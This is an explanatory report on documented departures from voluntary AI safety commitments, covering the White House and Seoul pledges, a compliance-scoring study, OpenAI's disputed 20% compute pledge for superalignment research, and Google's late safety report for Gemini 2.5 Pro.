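# Documented departures from voluntary AI safety commitments and their consequences

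## What AI companies promised and how outsiders check it

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public safety promises that AI companies are not legally required to make. Since 2023 the leading developers have made them to governments, their own staff and the public. They include promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft and publish the test results. When the companies made these promises, none carried a sanction, such as a fine or court order, for a breach. Critics have since accused several companies of departing from their promises, either by falling short of the wording or evident purpose or by revising the promises to make them weaker. The best-documented disputes concern OpenAI's pledge to give computing power to safety research, Google's late safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and safety rules that companies interpreted narrowly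 or rewrote.

### The promises

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust, now usually called the White House commitments. The fact sheet in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, filed as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to publish a report with each significant new release covering the safety tests and the model's limitations.

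These duties apply to fewer models than they first appear to. Where the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it allowed a company to release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without reporting on it. The September group's version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), used the company's own frontier instead, so the promise applied to any model stronger than the best one the signatory had already produced.

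Neither text specifies a penalty or an inspector. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration presented them as a first step towards binding rules, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". Within days of the July announcement, the lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023) concluded in *Biden administration secures commitment leading AI developers* that the promises were probably not directly enforceable, because they were neither a statute nor a regulation.

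Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments secured a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and most of the large American developers. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

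The central promise at Seoul was that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme case, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risk below its threshold. Other clauses cover testing and disclosure, and one lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, welcomed the promise in the British press release and added that regulation would "obviously" have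 to accompany it.

Some companies already had safety frameworks. METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories. The other eight were not on METR's list ten months after the deadline: 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.

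The twelve frameworks also differ in content. By METR's count, nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve allow for revision, which matters for the later cases because each company judges its own compliance and can change its own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but no such law applied to the early frameworks.

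### What can hold a company to its word

Breaking a promise can damage a company's reputation even when there is no formal sanction. Customers or investors may turn away, but only if they hear of the breach and can tell the company apart from its competitors. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes arise in industries that citizens and governments distrust or regard as inherently unsafe. In those industries, reputation belongs largely to the industry as a whole, so a firm that cuts corners bears only part of the damage and shares in the credit that more careful firms earn.

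Employees can press a company to keep its safety promises. A researcher who joined because of those promises may leave when the company drops them, and skilled AI researchers are costly to replace. Employees also know things outsiders cannot look up, such as how much computing power a team actually received. But the public can learn this from them only if they are free to speak, and a contract that forbids criticism can keep them quiet even after they leave.

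Governments can also offer or withhold things companies want, such as contracts or a say in drafting rules. They need access to a company's models or records, and they must be willing to object when they don't get it. An early episode in Britain suggests that they are not always willing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the promised access to the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (since renamed the AI Security Institute). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the new Seoul agreements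 "speak for themselves".

The threat of regulation gives a whole industry a reason to behave. It works best when legislators can act but would hold off if companies kept their promises. The White House commitments fit that description only loosely, because the administration said from the start that it would seek binding law whatever the companies did. A company might still have hoped that good conduct would lead to milder rules.

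These pressures have no effect on a breach that outsiders cannot detect. Investors, officials and journalists need to compare what the company promised with what it did, but for most safety work the only evidence is inside the company.

### A test from the chemical industry

Scholars debated whether voluntary promises work without penalties long before AI companies made any. Many economists expected such promises to fail because poor performers would join to disguise themselves (adverse selection) and members would adopt the code but put too little effort into following it (moral hazard). Other researchers thought that peer shaming, new norms and the exchange of good practice could take the place of penalties. In 2000, King and Lenox tested both views in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

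The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Public trust had collapsed over the previous decade, especially after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with over a hundred management practices. The codes specified procedures but let firms set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount. Firms graded their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

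King and Lenox had unusually good data: the yearly reports on toxic releases that the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected from manufacturing plants since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. About 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the yearly change in that score.

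Members improved more slowly than non-members. The firm-level gap was small, at 0.045 a year compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in yearly change, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warned against strongly asserting that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

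A comparison over time gave a similar result. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about two. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. They also found that firms dirtier than their peers were more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

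King and Lenox's explanation was that membership can act as a "smoke screen". When all members can claim the same membership, outsiders find it harder to identify the poor performers, who then have less reason to change. They contrasted this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants, which had twice given its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator. The regulator inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge a single firm.

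King and Lenox listed most of the study's limitations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more than they did. The data cover toxic releases but not accidents or suppliers' handling of chemicals, where members might have done better. The models account for less than a tenth of the variation in improvement, and the study covers only one industry.

The finding that members progressed more slowly applies to Responsible Care in the 1990s. By 2002 the industry could reply, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The same researchers kept their diagnosis in later work. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) drew on several follow-up studies and still named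 adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main obstacles. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argued that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need a clear and impartial check on compliance.

### Scoring sixteen AI companies

King and Lenox could measure results because plants had to report them. Researchers studying AI companies had no such mandatory reports and relied on what the companies chose to publish. The most thorough attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covered all sixteen companies that signed the commitments.

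The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original wording. For every company, they gathered model cards (documents reporting a model's capabilities and tests), policies, research papers and blog posts published up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them then separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving one point if the company's own published material showed that it had done what it promised and zero otherwise. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the disagreements are a fair sign of how much room the wording left for interpretation.

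The commitment on model weights shows how the method works. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The companies promised to limit access to people whose job requires it, to set up a programme for detecting insider threats and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Wang and colleagues made each of these three measures an indicator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned two points because it had described specific security measures for weights and had mentioned an insider risk programme in its safety framework. It missed the point on access because it discussed tools for managing access in the framework but did not state that it used them to restrict access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored two out of three, while Amazon and Google each scored one.

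| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

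The companies averaged 53% overall. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises suited the first group's business better.

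Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, with eleven companies at zero. Those headline figures are based on a score of zero for Palantir, but the study's score table gives Palantir all three points. If the table is correct, the average is 23%, still the lowest, and ten companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required signatories to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Several of the companies that scored zero also develop few models themselves, so a promise to protect weights barely applied to them.

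The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models received the points for marking AI-generated content by default, which is how Anthropic got four of its 24 points. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point on protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though it encrypts messages on its platforms end to end, which keeps anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

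On other points, Wang and colleagues were stricter than the companies. Salesforce counted its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, towards the commitment on outside reporting. They gave it no point because it had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems. Disputes like this are hard to settle because the White House never defined how much a company had to do to meet a commitment. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, and suggested that companies publish a report on each promise six months after making it.

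The study also has no comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members, so it shows what signatories disclosed but not whether they did more than they would have without signing. Some of the practices it credits are ordinary marketing, such as describing what a new model can do, which earned all sixteen companies a point. The scores describe the end of 2024, and later assessments such as the 2026 AI Safety Index, a scorecard of company practices, cover more recent conduct.

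Wang and colleagues scored companies using only what the companies had deliberately disclosed, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They did this for fairness, since each company could then raise its score by publishing more. The choice matters most to anyone looking for broken promises, because even a well-documented accusation from a former employee or a journalist could not lower a company's score.

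## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety research

OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, but it has been accused of breaking a safety commitment. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of its compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, to research on controlling future AI systems. Less than a year later, people familiar with the research told a journalist that the team doing it had received far less. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise, so this departure is alleged.

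### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Existing methods relied on human supervision, which OpenAI expected to fail once models became much smarter than their supervisors. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that researcher's work.

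OpenAI said in the opening summary that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", this time to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI left open who would get the compute and how it would be spread over the four years. It was clearer that the promise covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. That was still a large amount. Leike posted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

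### What the team received

The first detailed evidence came from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power ...* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about six anonymous sources. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the sources said the team's regular share was far below 20%. The team's researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. All the sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

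The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the board crisis could not have caused it.

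Leike made part of the complaint publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He did not say how much compute the team had received.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". According to the profile, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it actually received 1 to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

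According to the profile, OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it was keeping its better hardware for profitable work. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it does not dispute the estimate of 1 to 2%. The two articles support each other, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, and the estimates rest on their accounts rather than on a published budget.

Two former employees discussed the safety teams under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another safety team, said it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without such work. The Mendocino Voice's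 (2026) report of her testimony does not mention the 20%. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the case was not about the pledge.

### What counts as 20%

One of Kahn's sources said there had never been a clear method for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. To see how much these readings differ, suppose the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year.

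| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Only the first reading amounts to a fifth of the 400 units of capacity available over the four years. The other two amount to a fifth of one year's capacity, or 5% of the four-year total, so they are already generous to OpenAI.

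An allocation of 1 to 2 units a year would be at most a tenth of what the first reading requires and at most two-fifths of what the second requires. It would not break the promise under the third reading, because OpenAI could still deliver nearly everything in the final year, and nobody can show a shortfall until that year ends in July 2027. Late delivery would keep the promise only if other teams can receive the compute, because OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within the first year.

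The New Yorker's percentage also has a different base from the pledge, because it is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown after July 2023. If capacity had doubled, 1 to 2% of it would equal 2 to 4 units in the example, still short of 5. For 2% to equal 20 units, capacity would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months the team existed. Kahn's sources avoided this problem by comparing the team's share with the July 2023 amount. Neither comparison accounts for the age of the chips, which would make the team's share worth less than its size suggests.

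### The resignations and OpenAI's answer

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. (The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony puts this at the end of 2024, but Kahn reported it within days, in May.)

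Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put much more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories for making later, more powerful models safe. The pledge had been meant to support the second kind of work. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the compute.

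Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back vested shares if they criticised it. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit documents.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators sent Altman a letter asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking, and if not, to state the actual percentage. They also asked for documents on how it planned to meet the White House commitments.

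Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was upholding its commitment to devote at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. He added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI had committed the compute to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so by answering yes OpenAI avoided giving one. It answered more firmly on the exit agreements, saying it would not enforce bans on criticism unless the agreement bound both sides.

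By then the promise existed in several versions:

| Version | 20% of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, summary | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four-year goal | "This effort", after naming the new team |
| Announcement, main text | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' letter | OpenAI's computing resources | None given | AI safety research |
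| Kwon's reply | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | Safety work across the company |
| Altman's post | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety work across the company |

The senators made the promise larger by leaving out the July 2023 base, but they also made it easier to meet by describing its purpose as "AI safety", which covers far more than aligning superintelligence. Kwon restored a limit on the base and kept the broad purpose, the combination that requires the least of OpenAI.

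The original text gives OpenAI some support, because a promise to the Superalignment team alone is not the only fair reading. In the main passage, the company assigned the compute to a problem and expected several teams to work on it. At least one newspaper, the South China Morning Post, read it that way at the time, reporting that the 20% would go to solving the problem and that OpenAI was forming a new team "in addition".

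But Kwon's version is much broader than "many teams". In the announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and reduce risks such as misuse and bias. If those efforts count towards the 20%, the company could meet part of its pledge with work it was already doing. Altman later described the category even more loosely, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects" (quoted in Tech Brew).

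The amounts are also hard to explain if the pledge covered only superintelligence alignment but counted other teams' work on it. In the example above, if the main team used 2 units in a year, other teams would have had to use 18 to reach 20, or 3 to reach even 5. According to AIwire, Leike had said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined Superalignment, so it is unclear who would have used nine times as much. Murati also reportedly called the commitment unrealistic, which she would have had little reason to do if other teams had been using the rest of the promised compute.

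### Where the promise stands

OpenAI appears never to have published how much compute it uses for safety, under any of these definitions, though it does track how it uses its chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that new security restrictions had cut the chips allocated to its Astra models in one set of training workloads by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. It gave no comparable figure for safety research.

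A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) did report that the company's systems for watching models for dangerous behaviour need roughly a fifth as much compute as running the models they watch. That fifth is measured against the monitored activity, not all of OpenAI's compute, and it goes to monitoring rather than research. Under Kwon's broad reading, however, OpenAI could count this compute towards the pledge. The company wrote only that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research itself.

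OpenAI had not withdrawn the promise by the spring of 2026. On 12 May an archiving service captured a company safety page that still described a Superalignment team and a commitment of "20% of our compute", according to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*. OpenAI had dissolved the team two years earlier. The page also didn't mention that the 20% was based on OpenAI's compute as of July 2023. The gap between that amount and 20% of current compute widens as the company's capacity grows. If capacity had increased tenfold since the announcement, 20% of it would be 200 units a year in the example above, while the original promise would require at most 20, or 2% of the new total.

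The research problem remains unsolved. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Missing the four-year research goal would not break a promise, because OpenAI warned in 2023 that it might not succeed, but it attached no such warning to the compute pledge. The four years end in July 2027, but outsiders will still be unable to check whether OpenAI kept that pledge unless it discloses how much compute it used and which work it counted as safety.

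## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published the first one 22 days later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google says it is meeting them, so this departure is alleged. The two sides agree on most of the dates but dispute what the commitments required.

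### What Google promised

Google signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. (TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) both put the summit in February.) Under commitment I, in AGORA's copy of the text, companies will "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems", including "before deploying that model or system". They "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Suitable evaluators include independent testers, a company's home government and other bodies approved by that government.

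Under commitment VIII, companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors" (such as governments, academics and civil society) take part in assessing the risks of their models.

Commitment VII requires "public transparency" on how a company carries out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The signatories also affirmed good practices such as reporting publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations. None of these clauses sets a deadline, and the text never defines "deploying". The White House promise of a report with each significant release better supports a complaint about lateness, but the parliamentarians relied on the Seoul commitments.

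### From the release to the letter

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that the card will come with the full launch |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that the missing card appears to break several promises |
| 16 April | Google publishes a first card with no dangerous-capability results and no mention of outside testers |
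| 28 April | Google expands the card, adding those results and a mention of unnamed "third party external testers" |
| June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | The parliamentarians' letter appears, and TIME reports that UK AISI received the model only after its release |

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was seven pages long. Google wrote that it had tested the model "prior to release" and listed its safety framework's tests among the types used, but it gave no results from them. The safety figures it published covered everyday matters, such as how often the model broke content rules compared with an older Gemini.

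*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling Google's safety report "meager". He thought the gaps suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before releasing the model, and still hadn't. Another possibility, he said, was that Google had the results but now withheld them until a model reached all its users.

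The expanded card was 17 pages long. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, counted eight pages on the most severe risks and half a page on external evaluations. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. In the 9 May version of the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google reported that the model had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the alert threshold for assisting serious cyberattacks. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level, and it was speeding up its safeguards. The public had been using the model for more than a month when Google published these findings.

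PauseAI UK, a campaign group, organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Some sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The number of signatories later rose to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, calls on Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had noticed apparent violations elsewhere and had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

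### Google's defence

Google argued that it had tested the model and that the safety report was not yet due. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed internal evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited one that let Google collect feedback and improve the model. She said that when the model had its production launch, Google would publish a card describing the tests it had already run.

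After the first model card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a full technical report once per model family. In August it told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that UK AISI and other outside testers helped check its models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

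The claim that the release was limited is the weakest part of this defence. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had offered the model to all of the Gemini app's free users, hundreds of millions of people, and posted that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". The card Google published in April was also for the same model, with only the label changed from "experimental" to "preview". Its benchmark scores came from the experimental version of 25 March, and in May Google renamed the model "experimental" throughout the card.

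### The accusations against the wording

Publishing the card late did not clearly break any Seoul commitment. Google owed the public some account of its risk assessment, but the commitments set no deadline, and a company could argue that a month was soon enough. Still, the delay defeated much of the purpose of public reporting, because users and outside experts had no test results while the model was spreading. The letter was less accurate about what Google eventually published. The signatories said only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after the release, which fits the first card but not the 17-page version.

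Commitment I is clearer. It required Google to assess the model's risks before deploying it. If "deploying" has its ordinary meaning, that duty applied by 25 March, whatever Google called the release. Google says it met the duty, and no outsider has shown otherwise, but its own documents leave some doubt about whether it assessed the most serious risks in time. In its April statement to Fortune, Google mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the dangerous-capability tests in the safety framework. In the May card, it dropped the words "prior to release" from its description of the testing. It also said that results from the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

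Google may therefore have relied partly on a forecast when it released the model and completed some of the tests later. The edit does not prove this, because by May the card covered a second version of the model and Google had reworded much of it. A forecast might satisfy commitment I, which does not prescribe a method of assessment. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to cross the cyberattack alert threshold, so tests on its predecessor were a poor substitute for tests on the model itself.

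The text best supports the accusation under commitment VIII. A company may choose not to involve outsiders, but the words "if at all" mean it should then say so. Google published nothing about outside testing of this model for 34 days and did not answer Fortune's questions about the British and American government institutes. In the April update, Google added only that outside testers had examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It did not report their findings.

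PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, alleged that Google broke the "spirit" of commitment I and "explicitly violated" commitment VIII by not stating whether governments took part. The second charge is somewhat overstated. The commitment doesn't require companies to name their testers, answer journalists or give a separate explanation for each model, and Google could argue that a general account of its practice was enough. Still, an explanation that doesn't say whether any government was involved omits the first example in the commitment's text.

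Google also did not have to give the model to UK AISI. The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. It requires outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the agreement on access before release was made at the separate Bletchley summit in 2023. However, Google's late disclosure weakens its August statement, which described checks by UK AISI as part of the company's "development process". The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, so it could not have influenced the decision to release the model. Google told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model, but TIME did not report when they received it.

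### Other missing and late reports in 2025

Other signatories also fell behind that year. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. It said it had tested the tool rigorously. In April it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments do cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Google's May card lists scores that support OpenAI's claim. GPT-4.1 scored 66% on a test of graduate-level science, while OpenAI's o3 scored 83%. Meta published a card for Llama 4, and critics objected to its brevity rather than its timing. xAI, which had signed in Seoul but not at the White House, launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and TIME's article includes no explanation from the company. If Grok 4 was a frontier model,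 xAI had less of an excuse than OpenAI, because it had also promised to report publicly on such models.

### What Google did afterwards

The letter's one immediate result was that Google, when TIME asked about it, named three outside testers and said when UK AISI had received the model. Google had left a similar question unanswered in April.

The British government's role is less clear. The signatories had made no requests of ministers, and neither TIME nor Fortune reported a government response when the letter appeared. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans to regulate AI. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI.

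Google launched its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This time, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* linked to a model card in the launch announcement. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card was published late, in April, the new model was labelled a "preview". Google wrote that it had given UK AISI "early access", and again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

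Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, also described what outside testers had found. On chemical and biological risks, they judged that the model could save trained users time but gave less skilled users little help and sometimes hindered them. They had examined a similar earlier version, which Google considered as capable as the final one. The report did not name the testers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody could therefore check Google's account with them.

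The timing of Google's changes suggests that the letter influenced them, but does not prove it. Press criticism had begun in April, and Google was already publishing more before the letter. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, contained detailed dangerous-capability results, including a warning that the model might be nearing the critical level for biological and other weapons. Google revised its safety framework on 22 September, only 24 days after the letter, so it had probably started that work before the letter. The letter may have had more influence on Google's decision to name external testers. The Deep Think card mentioned such testers without identifying them, and Google named some only when a journalist asked about the letter.

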